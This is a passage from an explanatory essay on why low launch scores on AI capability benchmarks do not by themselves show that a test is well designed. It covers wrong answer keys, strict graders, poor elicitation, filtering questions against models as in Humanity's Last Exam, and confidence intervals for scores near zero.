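# When a low score is evidence of a well-designed capability evaluation

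## Why low scores are taken as a sign of a good test, and what else produces them

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, such as solving equations, repairing a program or reading a contract. Most are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that anyone can give to any model, so that the results are comparable. Each question or task, called an item, has a reference answer, or key, that the benchmark treats as correct, and a grader decides whether a response matches it. For a multiple-choice exam, the grader is a few lines of code that compare letters. For a programming task, it may be a suite of several hundred tests, and for an essay, it may be a person or another model. The score is usually the share of items that the model gets right.

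Suppose a team wants to know whether models can read railway timetables, so it writes 100 questions, each worth one point. One question shows a page of departures and asks when the 9:40 from the coast reaches the capital. The answer key lists 12:15, and a short program awards the point if the last line of the response is exactly "12:15". A model that earns 30 points scores 30%.

The test is meant to measure the ability to read timetables, which psychological testing calls the construct. The 30% is the share of answers whose text matches the answer key. Construct validity is the degree to which that score supports claims about the skill. The score could overstate the skill if the model met the items in its training data and recited the answers without reading the timetables. It could also understate the skill, since a model that reads timetables perfectly could score zero by adding "am" or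 "pm" to every time.

Builders of new benchmarks often announce them by reporting that the best models do badly. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) presents its test of eleven valuable fields, from chip design to law, as "a true frontier-level benchmark: even the best model scores just 12%". The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given time, and the paper offers the low score as evidence that the test is frontier-level. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) reports an even lower result. None of the nine models it tested fully solved any of its 200 tasks, which gave them a working program and its documentation and asked for new source code that behaves the same way.

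### The case for launching low

Ofir Press, who helped create SWE-bench (a test in which models fix reported bugs in real Python projects) and ProgramBench, gives the most extreme version of this advice. *State of Benchmarks* quotes his guide, in which he advises builders to think of tests with systems "achieving -200% at launch" and to look for questions so hard that a threefold improvement would still leave models at zero. Scores can't be negative, but the figure means that models should have to improve a lot before they score above zero, so the test takes longer to become too easy.

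There is good reason to take low scores as a sign of a good test. A test can measure improvement only between its lowest and highest possible scores, so it stops distinguishing models once they score near the top. For example, two Qwen models scored 94.8% and 94.9% on MaScQA, an existing materials-science test, but 18.7 points apart on *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark of materials research.

The argument is stronger because a benchmark takes months to build and models improve in the meantime. *State of Benchmarks* puts the useful life of SWE-bench Verified, a vetted 500-item version of SWE-bench, at about 15 months. Version 1.0 of Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, came out in May 2025, and version 2.0 followed by November. *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark* recounts how models passed average human performance on most of an older benchmark, BIG-Bench, within a year.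 Researchers then made BIG-Bench Hard and, after models got nearly perfect scores on that, BIG-Bench Extra Hard.

Benchmarks also steer research. Andy Konwinski's post *ai benchmarks should be like unit tests* (2024) compares a good benchmark to a failing unit test, a small check that a programmer may write before the code that passes it. The failure shows what work remains. When Konwinski wrote, the leading system on SWE-bench scored 12.5%. Two years later Press, posting on Hacker News as ofirpress, called SWE-bench Verified saturated at 93.9%. The scores come from different versions of the test, so the gap between them doesn't measure progress exactly, but a test that models already passed in 2024 could not have shown this improvement.

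Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) concludes that new benchmarks must find where models still struggle. Jason Wei, who built two widely used benchmarks, likewise warns in *Successful language model evals* against tests that saturate too quickly. GLUE and SuperGLUE, the standard language tests of the late 2010s, lost their users because they saturated too quickly.

### MATH, and what came with its low score

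The best historical example of useful headroom is MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) reported accuracies between 2.9% and 6.9%. (Later writers often give the launch score as 6.2%, but that was the result for one of the smaller models.) Accuracy rose so slowly with model size that, if the trend had continued, a model would have needed about 10^35 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, to reach 40%. Hendrycks and colleagues called that impractical and concluded that progress would need new algorithms.

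*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) gives 94.8% as the best reported accuracy on MATH by early 2025. MATH therefore had close to 90 points of usable range, which the field took about four years to cross. Wei counts it among the successful benchmarks of its period, used in most papers on language models. MATH has since become saturated. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no score on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset, but adds that developers may omit a test for reasons other than saturation.

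But the MATH paper, published in 2021, reported more than a low score. Every problem came with a full worked solution. The grading rules treated 0.5 and 1/2 as the same answer, and allowed for differences in units, spacing and the order of factors. Hendrycks and colleagues also gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and an indifferent one solved 13. Two who liked the subject solved 14 and 15. Two with strong competition records, one of them a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solved 18 each. The medallist's two mistakes were arithmetic errors. The sample is small, but the scores rise with mathematical skill, as one would expect if the test measures it, and they show that people could solve most of the sampled problems. Without this evidence, the 6.9% score would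 have been much harder to interpret.

Historical examples are also subject to a selection effect. MATH comes to mind because it worked. People would be unlikely to cite a benchmark on which models scored 5% at launch because a third of its answer keys were wrong.

### Where the headroom argument stops

Headroom makes a test less useful for comparing models at launch. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) models an item's power to separate systems as greatest when its difficulty is close to their capability. If an item is far too hard, every system fails it and it separates none of them. A test built strictly to the -200% recipe would therefore not show which of today's models is better, and would become useful only as models improved. ProgramBench's 0% lasted about a week before GPT 5.5 solved one of the easiest tasks, a terminal animation called cmatrix, according to Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2*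 (2026), an interview with ProgramBench's lead author, John Yang. Yang recalled that people had called SWE-bench impossible at its release too.

A useful test also doesn't have to start with low scores. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of easy questions on which the top five models scored 96% to 98% in single attempts. It then required consistent success across repeated attempts and closely related versions of each question, and the same models' scores spread out between 80.5% and 92.4%. The stricter scoring rule created room for improvement without harder questions.

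People who recommend difficult benchmarks also recommend other qualities. Wei lists seven ways to spoil a benchmark: too few examples, mistakes in the items, needless complexity, laborious set-up, a task nobody cares about, incorrect grading and, last, quick saturation. Low scores are something to aim for while building a test. Treating them afterwards as evidence of quality reverses that advice. Even if good tests are hard for current models, a test that is hard for them is not necessarily good.

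In *What does your benchmark actually measure?* (2026), Shashwat Goel objects to the aim itself, though not to hard tests as such. Goel argues that once a test matters, developers find the easiest way to raise the score, which has repeatedly turned out to be something other than the skill the test is named after. Goel concludes that builders should minimise the score that remains after someone has tried hard to raise it.

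### Six ways to score 30%

Many different situations can produce the same score on the invented timetable test. The builders hope the cause is missing capability, meaning that the model gets 70 of 100 journeys wrong because it cannot read a timetable. It confuses columns and overlooks the footnote about Sundays.

Scores may also be low because the answer key is wrong. The writer of the item about the 9:40 train might have added incorrectly and entered 12:05, so a correct answer is marked wrong. Or two trains might leave at 9:40, and the key gives the answer for the one the writer had in mind, though the question doesn't specify which. Wei describes this problem in Natural Questions, a set of factual questions he used for a long time. GPT-4 became good enough that when its answer differed from the benchmark's, the benchmark was more likely to be wrong, and Wei stopped using it.

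Grading can be faulty even when the answer key is correct. A grading program can reject correct work, as the one that rejects "12:15 pm" does, or accept wrong work. More can go wrong when the item is a long task for an agent, a model that acts through tools over many steps. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examines the records behind the third version of Terminal-Bench, where each task combines an instruction, files, software dependencies, an execution environment, a reference solution and a grading program, any of which can break. It identifies 125 tasks that no model had legitimately passed. Two of them appear as 0% in a results table for different reasons. Models failed iron-codex 33 times, typically after long effort, although the task author's own solution passed the grader. All 18 attempts at pipeline-tied-weights ended in an infrastructure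 failure before the model had done any substantive work.

After screening the 125 tasks, the researchers kept 78 that may be truly difficult. Another 26 had an identifiable fault, and the evidence did not settle whether anyone could solve the remaining 21. The evidence for the 78 is also limited, because the archive has only one run of the reference solution for 53 of them.

A grader can also be accurate but very strict. This isn't a flaw, but it affects what a score of zero means. ProgramBench counts a task as solved only if the rebuilt program passes every test, and the median task has 770 tests. If a program had a 99.5% chance of passing each test, and the tests were independent, it would pass all 770 about 2% of the time. The tests aren't independent, so this is only an illustration. Yang and colleagues therefore also report near misses. The best model passed at least 95% of the tests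 on 3% of tasks.

A low score can result from poor elicitation, which is a fault in how the test was run. Elicitation covers the prompt, tools, time and number of attempts that a model gets to show what it can do. If the timetable team demands an immediate answer with no working, it measures something narrower than it meant to. Goel remarks that using realistic prompts is sometimes enough to show that a paper on a "hard" benchmark underestimated the models. In the ProgramBench results, GPT 5.4 averaged 16 calls per task, out of an allowance of 1,000 steps, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 475. GPT 5.4 may have been unable to make more progress after 16 calls, or a different prompt might have kept it working; the score is zero in either case. What counts as good elicitation also changes with the models. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues found that having models write out their steps before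 answering lowered accuracy on MATH, but by 2025 Vendrow and colleagues were asking for step-by-step reasoning from every model that didn't do it unprompted.

The choice of items can also produce a low score. Suppose the timetable team wrote 400 questions, ran the best available model on them, and kept mostly those it got wrong. That model would score low because of the selection, whether the discarded questions were easier or the model was just unlucky on the ones that stayed. Goel's essay uses this kind of filtering as its main example of what goes wrong when builders minimise launch scores.

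Finally, the test may be truly hard, but for reasons that have little to do with the intended skill. The team might have scanned its timetables from a faded 1950s booklet. Even with a correct answer key, a fair grader and no time limit, most of the model's failures could then come from smudged digits, and the 30% would accurately measure how well it reads faded print. Unlike the other faults, this one can be missed even when someone checks every answer in the key, because the answers are all correct.

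Several of these causes can lower scores in the same benchmark, and the question is usually how much each contributes. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues also found this mix earlier in the process, among 555 task submissions that never entered the benchmark. Reviewers rejected many for being too easy. Models failed others, but reviewers rejected those for ambiguous instructions, unreliable grading or results that varied from run to run.

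### The arithmetic of a score

A short equation makes part of this precise. Call an item flawed if its key is wrong, its wording leaves the answer undetermined, or its grader rejects correct work or accepts incorrect work. Let f be the flaw rate, the share of items that are flawed. Let p be the model's pass rate on the sound items and q its pass rate on the flawed ones. The score S is the weighted average of the two:

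S = (1 − f)p + fq

A reader of a launch announcement learns S and wants to know p. With f = 0 and p = 0.30, the score is 30%. With f = 0.5, p = 0.60 and q = 0, so that half the items are flawed and no response to them earns a point, the score is again 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0 = 30%. The model in the second case is twice as good at the sound items. Holding q at zero, any flaw rate from 0 to 0.70 fits a score of 30%:

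| Flaw rate f | Pass rate on sound items p | Score S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 30% |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 30% |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 30% |
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 30% |

The last row describes a model that has mastered the skill completely and a test that conceals the fact.

Since p cannot exceed 1, S cannot exceed 1 − f when q is zero, and so f cannot exceed 1 − S. A score of 12% is compatible with any flaw rate up to 88%. A score of 94.8%, the figure for MATH in early 2025, leaves room for at most 5.2%. As far as the soundness of the items goes, then, a high score is far more informative than a low one, and the strongest score-based evidence that MATH was mostly sound arrived when the test was nearly used up. (The bound needs q to be near zero. If models have memorised wrong keys, or the grader accepts bad work, q rises and the bound loosens.)

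The same equation explains why flaws attract so little attention at launch. The share of a model's failures that fall on flawed items is f(1 − q)/(1 − S). Suppose 5% of a test's items are flawed and models fail all of them (q = 0). When models pass 7% of the sound items, about 5% of their failures fall on flawed ones, so someone who reads a sample of failures will find mostly real model errors. When models pass 95% of the sound items, about 51% of their failures fall on flawed ones, even if the test hasn't changed. Wei ran into this threshold with Natural Questions.

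Wrong keys and faulty grading are represented in the equation by f and q. The other rival explanations have no terms of their own and instead affect p. Poor elicitation lowers p below what the model could achieve on the same items, filtering lowers it by changing which sound items are included, and smudged digits lower it for a reason unrelated to timetables. Someone who knew f and q exactly could solve for p, but would still have to work out what p measures.

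### How far a low score should move a reader

A low score can still count as evidence of good design. The condition is that low scores be more common among well-designed tests than among badly designed ones, and the strength of the evidence depends on how much more common. Bayes' rule gives the exact form. The odds that a test is sound, after one learns that its launch score was low, are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

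likelihood ratio = P(low score | sound test) / P(low score | flawed test)

A low score is weak evidence that a test is sound if flawed tests produce low scores almost as often. Suppose, for illustration, that the best model scores below 10% at launch on 60% of sound tests and 50% of flawed ones. Such a score is then 0.60/0.50 = 1.2 times as likely on a sound test as on a flawed one. A reader who began with a 50% chance that the test is sound should move to about 55%, and one who began at 70% should move to about 74%.

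The ratio need not even exceed 1. Flaws usually lower scores, because a model seldom matches a wrong answer key by accident. Of two equally difficult tests, the flawed one will therefore tend to have the lower score at launch. If the invented frequencies were 50% for sound tests and 60% for flawed ones, the ratio would be 0.83, and a low score would reduce the even-odds reader's confidence that the test is sound to about 45%. But careless builders may also write easy items, which would raise scores. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between, say, exam questions and agent tasks.

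The direction of the evidence is clearer for a single task, where a zero from every agent makes it slightly less likely that anyone can solve the task as published. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues point out that when an ordinary agent honestly passes a task, at least one workable route to a solution exists. That assurance is missing if every agent fails.

A low score would be even weaker evidence if every builder followed the advice. They would revise each test until models failed it and announce it only then, so nearly all sound tests and nearly all flawed ones would launch with low scores, and the likelihood ratio would approach 1. The launch score would then reflect current practice in building benchmarks and provide no evidence about the quality of a particular test.

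A low score can be strong evidence that a model has not memorised a benchmark's answers. Press (2026) responds to the complaint that models have already trained on the public material behind SWE-bench and ProgramBench by noting that scores began near 0%. A model that had memorised the reference answers would score high, whether or not those answers were right, so a score near zero is much more likely without memorisation than with it. However, this is evidence only about the models of that date, and it doesn't show whether the benchmark's items are sound.

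To judge whether a test is sound, a reader needs evidence that sound tests often produce and flawed tests rarely do. When Kamradt (2025) announced ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, pure language models scored 0%, and at least two people had solved each task. The human result is the better evidence of soundness, because people would rarely solve a puzzle with a wrong key or an undetermined answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of sound tests and 20% of flawed ones would pass this kind of check. The ratio is 4, so a reader who began at even odds would now put the probability that the test is sound at 80%. If the low score is independent evidence with its ratio of 1.2, adding it raises that probability to about 83%.

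The checks below provide this stronger evidence. They start with how the builders chose the questions, because a test made of questions that models had already failed would produce low scores at launch whether or not it was well written.

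## Checking whether questions were kept because models failed them

Filtering against models means building a benchmark from questions that existing models get wrong. A team writes more questions than it needs, runs one or more models on them, and discards the questions that the models answered correctly. The rest become the test, usually after some human review.

### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

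Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 academic questions, from mathematics to classics, with short answers that can be graded automatically. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built it with the data company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, nearly 1,000 contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. The prizes gave contributors a direct financial reason to find questions that models failed.

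*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how questions were tested on models before human review. The organisers' system put each question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also put text-only questions to o1-mini and o1-preview. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if the models did no better than chance. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

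Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored the questions against a rubric and sent comments to the contributors. In another round, organisers and expert reviewers approved or rejected the best questions. Reviewers did not have to verify a contributor's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes, which matters for questions that might take a specialist an afternoon to solve.

The first public version had 2,700 questions. Over the following weeks, the organisers removed errors that readers had reported and, in effect, filtered the questions a second time. They flagged any question that a model answered correctly with web search but incorrectly without it, checked the flagged questions by hand, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. They replaced some of the removed questions from a backup pool and finalised the set at 2,500 in April 2025.

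GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the final set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8.0%. All three models had been used to help choose the questions. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design", and an explainer from the University of Sydney (2026) makes the stronger claim that they "were the point".

Scores have risen a lot since then. According to figures that R&D World (2026) compiled from the developers' own documents, by June 2026 Claude Mythos 5 had reached 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them, and GPT-5.5 had reached 41.4% and 52.2%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the latest result, 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. The 8% came from a model without tools, so the closest comparison is with Claude Mythos 5's 59.0%, about a year and a half later. Scale Labs runs every model with a standard prompt, and the highest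 score on its leaderboard is 54.8%.

### Why the same model does better the second time

Because a model's answers vary between runs, it may solve a question nine times out of ten but miss it on the run that decides whether the question stays in the test. Filtering then keeps the question as if it were hard, even though the model will probably get it right on the next run. This is an example of regression to the mean. When people select cases for an extreme result that was partly luck, the next measurement tends to be less extreme.

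Suppose the timetable team has written 400 questions, and the best available model has a 90% chance of solving each of 200 easy ones and a 10% chance of solving each of 200 hard ones. On an average run, it misses 20 easy questions and 180 hard ones. The team keeps only these 200 questions and reports that the best model scores 0%. If someone else runs the same model on them, it will on average solve 90% of the 20 easy questions and 10% of the 180 hard ones. That is 18 of each, for a score of 36 out of 200, or 18%. This could be reported as an 18-point gain in reading timetables, even though the model hasn't changed.

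*What does your benchmark actually measure?*, Goel's essay criticising the pursuit of low launch scores, gives a more extreme example. A builder tests a frontier model, keeps only the 30% of questions it gets wrong, and launches the benchmark with that model scoring 0%. A comparable new model should score 70% if the questions are independent draws from one distribution and the two models' errors are uncorrelated, because the old model's failure on a question then doesn't help predict whether the new model will fail it. Goel adds that these assumptions don't hold in practice, since models tend to fail on the same questions and the discarded 70% may really have been easier.

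One formula covers both examples. For each item in the original pool, let g be the filter model's chance of solving it and h the chance of whichever model takes the finished test. If the builder keeps every item that the filter model misses once, the expected score is

score on kept items = mean(h) − cov(g, h) / (1 − mean(g))

where the means run over the whole pool, and the covariance, cov(g, h), measures how far the two models find the same items easy. In the timetable case the two models are the same, the mean is 0.5 and the covariance is 0.16, so the score is 0.5 − 0.16/0.5 = 0.18. In Goel's case the covariance is zero and nothing is subtracted from 0.70. If both models always solved the same 70% of items and always failed the rest, the covariance would be 0.21 and the score 0.70 − 0.21/0.30 = 0. How far scores rebound therefore depends on how much of the filter model's failure was luck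 or its own peculiar weakness, and how much other models share.

HLE gives some evidence on this. Phan and colleagues reran the screening models on the finished test, so the scores of 2.7% to 8.0% already include the rebound from zero. They attribute these scores to randomness in the models' output and warn that small changes near zero don't indicate progress. Models not used in the screening also did badly. Grok 2, whose developer had no model in the screen, scored 3.0%. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 6.6%, and o3-mini scored about 13% on the questions without images.

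Those figures would be unlikely if the models' errors were independent, because an outside model would then do as well on the kept questions as on the discarded ones. If at least one of the six screening models solved each discarded attempt, the six averaged at least one in six, or 17%, on those attempts. The outside models all scored below 17% on HLE. The comparison is rough, because human reviewers also chose among the questions that passed the screening, but most of HLE's difficulty in early 2025 seems to have been shared by the models of the time. Luck in the screening can explain only a small part of the later rise in scores.

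Even without any luck, filtering makes later progress look larger. Suppose an old model always solves the same half of a pool of questions, and a new model solves all of those and 80% of the rest. The score rises from 50% to 90% on the full pool, but from 0% to 80% on the half that the old model failed. Both results are accurate, but the gain looks twice as large on the filtered test. HLE's rise from 8% has the same problem, because the starting figure leaves out the expert-level questions that 2024 models could already answer.

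### How filtering concentrates wrong keys

A filter compares a model's response with the key, so it can't tell a wrong response from a wrong key. Suppose 20 of the timetable team's 400 questions, or 5%, have wrong keys, and the filter model never happens to give the wrong answer that the key demands. All 20 survive. Of the 380 sound questions, only those the model fails survive, and a better model leaves fewer of them:

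| Filter model's pass rate on sound items | Sound items kept | Wrong keys kept | Wrong keys as a share of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 380 | 20 | 5% |
| 50% | 190 | 20 | 10% |
| 80% | 76 | 20 | 21% |
| 95% | 19 | 20 | 51% |

The arithmetic is the same as for a model's failures on an unfiltered test, except that the failures now make up the whole benchmark. A perfect reader of timetables would score 79% on the test built with the 80% model and 49% on the one built with the 95% model. The second test would have a very low launch score, and more than half its questions would give credit only for wrong answers.

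Reviewers therefore need to check the keys more carefully after filtering with the strongest available model. To bring the share of wrong keys back down to the original 5%, they must catch the same percentage of wrong keys as the percentage of sound questions the filter model solved. If the model solved 80%, they must catch 16 of the 20 wrong keys, leaving 4 alongside 76 sound questions. If it solved 95%, they must catch 19, leaving 1 alongside 19 sound questions. A five-minute check is unlikely to catch that many on graduate-level questions, and audits have since found wrong keys in HLE. Scale Labs itself expects frontier models to hit a "noise ceiling" on the original set. If models earn nothing on broken questions, the 74.2% score means that at most about 26% of the set can be broken.

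The real concentration of faulty questions may be lower than the table suggests, because the filter removes a question when a common misconception leads both its writer and the model to the same wrong answer. The filter also concentrates ambiguous questions less than questions with wrong answer keys, since a model may pick the reading the writer had in mind.

### Measurements of filtering's effects

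Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) made the most direct measurements in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered each of four existing language datasets separately with 18 models, then tested all 18 on every filtered version. Their filtering method, AFLite, is more elaborate than HLE's. It converts each item into the filter model's internal numerical representation, trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, and removes the items that the classifiers predict correctly too often. It then repeats this on the remaining items.

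On MNLI, where a model must judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering. After the researchers filtered the items using the strongest model, no model scored above 45%, although the task was the same. Guessing gives about 33%. The scores were between 35% and 45%, so close that a few items could change the models' ranking, which also depended heavily on which model was used for filtering.

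Filtering hurt the models used as filters most. A model tested on questions filtered with the same pretrained model usually fell several places in the ranking, and it never rose. There were signs of the same effect in ANLI, a dataset of questions that people wrote specifically to fool a model. RoBERTa-Large, the target of ANLI's second and third rounds, scored markedly below chance on it, while most other models scored around chance.

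Phang and colleagues also looked for doubtful keys in MNLI and a similar dataset, SNLI. Five people had labelled each item, and the key was the majority's label. Agreement among the five was high for items that the filter removed at once. It was lower for items that survived, and fell further as the filter model got stronger, as expected from the table above. The result shows that filtering selects for items whose keys are least certain, but it doesn't give an error rate, because the researchers couldn't say whether the disputed items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

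These models were small by current standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the tasks were classification problems, so we shouldn't expect exactly the same drops on a test like HLE. But the mechanism doesn't depend on model size, and errors should become more concentrated as filter models improve.

### The case for filtering, and how to repair it

Filtering saves a great deal of expert time. At five minutes each, one reviewer would have needed 4,750 hours to check the roughly 57,000 attempts that HLE's screen stopped, all on questions that some model could already answer. Filtering also finds real weaknesses. Grok 2 was not one of the six models that HLE's contributors were trying to beat, yet it scored 3.0%, so the questions were hard for other models too. And a filter can improve a test if the filter model lacks the intended skill. Goel describes a simple classifier that often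 finds the right answer to a multiple-choice question from the options alone. Discarding the items it solves removes questions that a model could answer without understanding them.

The simplest fix is to run the filter model again after filtering and report that score in place of the automatic zero, so that the results used to select the questions aren't also used to score the model. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies the same principle to leaderboards, where the top model has often been lucky on the particular tasks. It picks the winner on one half of a benchmark's tasks and scores it on the other half, repeating this over 200 random splits.

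Selection depends less on luck when the model attempts each question more than once. If the timetable team keeps only questions that the model fails twice, an average of 2 of the 200 easy questions and 162 of the hard ones remain, and the model scores about 11% on the next run instead of 18%. If the team requires three failures, the score is close to 10%, the true rate on the hard questions. Filtering with several models from different developers also reduces the influence of any one model's quirks.

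But both of these make the problem of wrong keys worse, because every extra attempt can remove more sound questions while those with wrong keys stay. If two models each solve 80% of the sound timetable questions, and their errors are independent, only about 15 sound questions survive both, and the 20 questions with wrong keys make up 57% of the test. Phang and colleagues also point out that combining filter models might spread the harm more fairly but wouldn't stop the selection of disputed items. Builders who filter harder have to check keys more carefully, and do so after filtering, when there are fewer items to check and a larger share of them have wrong keys.

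Another option is to discard items that a panel of models passes almost always or almost never. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) compares 15 rules for selecting items, including some that do this and one that drops nothing. The paper is about statistical estimation, but such a rule would also remove most questions with wrong answer keys, because almost no model matches those keys. It would also remove the hardest sound questions, which reduces the benchmark's headroom.

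Setting aside a random sample before filtering avoids this trade-off. The timetable team could randomly choose 100 of its 400 questions, keep them all however the model answers, and publish scores for both the sample and the filtered questions. Scores of 50% on the sample and 18% on the filtered questions would show how much of the low score came from selection. With 100 questions, the 50% is uncertain by about 10 points either way, which is precise enough to detect a gap this large. The team could also audit the sample to estimate what share of the answer keys were wrong before filtering increased that share.

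Scores from outside models are useful even when no such sample exists. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, compares 15 models from the five families used in its construction with three general-purpose models from other families, question by question. The concern was that the families used to build the test might have an advantage. HLE raises the opposite concern, but the same comparison can detect an advantage or a disadvantage. Phang and colleagues advise builders not to measure a filtered test's difficulty with the models used to filter it.

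### What to look for in a benchmark's paper

Papers usually describe how questions were filtered in the data collection section or an appendix. A reader should look for the names and versions of the filter models, the number of attempts each made per question, and the rule for keeping a question. The results table should show whether the launch scores come from new runs and whether any of the models were not used in the filtering. If the best outside model scores far above the filter models, much of the advertised difficulty is specific to the filter models. Goel suggests asking what makes the kept questions harder than the discarded ones, and whether that difference is the skill the benchmark is named for. Readers can judge this if the paper prints a few discarded questions next to the kept ones.

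The same check applies to later versions. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety updated HLE-Rolling, a maintained version of the exam, replacing some easy questions with harder ones from a held-out set. A model's score could fall between versions even if the model did not change.

The two most useful numbers are the size of the original pool and the number of items that survived the filter. Dividing a guess at the pool's error rate by the fraction that survived gives the highest share of wrong keys to expect among the surviving items. About 13,000 of HLE's 70,000 attempts survived, or 19%. If 5% of the attempts had wrong keys, and no model gave the same wrong answer as the key, then about 27% of the questions that reached the human reviewers had wrong keys. A reader who finds a ratio like that should next check how long the reviewers had for each question and whether they worked out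 the answer before seeing the key.

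## Working out what scores near the floor can show

Every model may score near the bottom of a benchmark even if its builders chose the questions fairly. How much such a score can show depends on what a system with no skill would score, how many questions the benchmark has, and how the grader treats work that is nearly right.

### What a system with no skill would score

The floor of a test is the score a system gets with none of the intended capability. It is 25% for questions with four options, which is the average score from random guessing. The floor for open answers is usually close to zero, but it can be higher. Suppose every page of the invented timetable test lists 12 arrivals at the capital. A program that copies one of them at random scores about 8% without reading anything else. Agent tasks with all-or-nothing grading normally have a floor of zero, since random commands don't produce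 a working program, though a lax grader can raise it.

Random guessing is also a weak baseline, because an unskilled system might score higher with a simple strategy. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a study of exams that people take with an AI assistant, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) define the floor as the success rate of the best strategy that takes little effort and none of the target skill. On a benchmark, that strategy might be to always pick the longest option or to submit the starter files unchanged. Benchmark builders can run these strategies before launch and publish the results.

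A simple formula puts scores with different floors on one scale. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses on the rest, succeeding at the chance rate c. Its score is then S = k + (1 − k)c, which rearranges to

k = (S − c) / (1 − c)

A model that scores 28% on four-option questions is 4% of the way from chance to a perfect score, since (0.28 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.04. Its score is comparable to 4% on open-answer questions. Even that 4% could be luck, because random guessing on a 100-question test gets 28 or more right over a quarter of the time. On a 1,000-question test, it gets 280 or more right only about 2% of the time.

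The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly. A model that can rule out two of the four options will guess right half the time, and the formula counts part of that as knowledge, which is arguably fair. Models can also score below chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the last layers of a small Qwen model 80 times with different random numbers and trained each copy on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a four-option exam. When MMLU made up 5% of the mix, most copies scored near 0% because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. A score that far below the 25% expected from guessing is evidence about the format of a model's answers, but almost no evidence about its knowledge.

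### Error bars when almost nothing succeeds

The usual 95% error bar on a score p from N questions, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/N), works badly near zero. For a model that solves 1 task of 50, it runs from −1.9% to 5.9%. For a model that solves none, it has no width, as if the true success rate were known to be exactly zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked such intervals on simulated benchmarks with known true rates. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

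An exact method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, asks which true success rates would make the observed result reasonably likely. For 1 success in 50, the lower end is the rate at which one or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which one or none would:

1 − (1 − p)^50 = 0.025, so p = 0.05%

(1 − p)^50 + 50p(1 − p)^49 = 0.025, so p = 10.6%

A reported score of 2% is therefore compatible with true rates that differ by a factor of about 200. Bowyer and colleagues find the exact interval slightly too wide in practice and prefer either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is an approximation. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for small evaluations scored right or wrong. The Wilson interval here is 0.4% to 10.5%, and the choice of interval hardly changes the upper end.

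If the model solves 0 of 50 tasks, the result gives only an upper bound on its true solve rate. Solving (1 − p)^50 = 0.05 gives p = 5.8%, so at 95% confidence the true rate is below about 6%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this bound. Peh and colleagues tabulate how slowly it tightens. Ten failures in a row show only that the rate is below 26%, and it takes 29 to show that it is below 10% and 59 to show that it is below 5%.

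All these figures assume that the 50 tasks are independent draws from a larger population of similar tasks. If five questions share one passage, or ten tasks use the same awkward software library, the tasks provide less evidence than 50 independent ones would, so the true uncertainty is larger.

Comparisons between models are even less certain. Suppose one model solves 2 of 50 tasks and another solves 5. By Fisher's exact test, if the two models were equally good, 7 successes in 100 attempts would split at least this unevenly 44% of the time. With the first model still at 2, the second would need 10 successes to bring that figure below the usual 5% threshold (9 successes give 5.1%).

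Fisher's test is conservative, and a Bayesian calculation of the kind that Bowyer and colleagues recommend favours the second model more strongly. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, there is about an 87% chance that the second model is better. A reader may reasonably lean towards it, but there is very little evidence that it is "2.5 times as good". When both models attempted the same tasks, they should be compared task by task, which usually makes the comparison more precise. But even if the second model solved both of the first model's tasks and three more, the results differ on only three tasks, and if the models were equally good, the same model would solve all three a quarter of the time.

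### How much one answer reveals

More tasks would narrow these intervals, but tasks differ in how much they help. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, makes it possible to calculate the difference. Its two-parameter version gives the chance that a model of ability θ passes an item as

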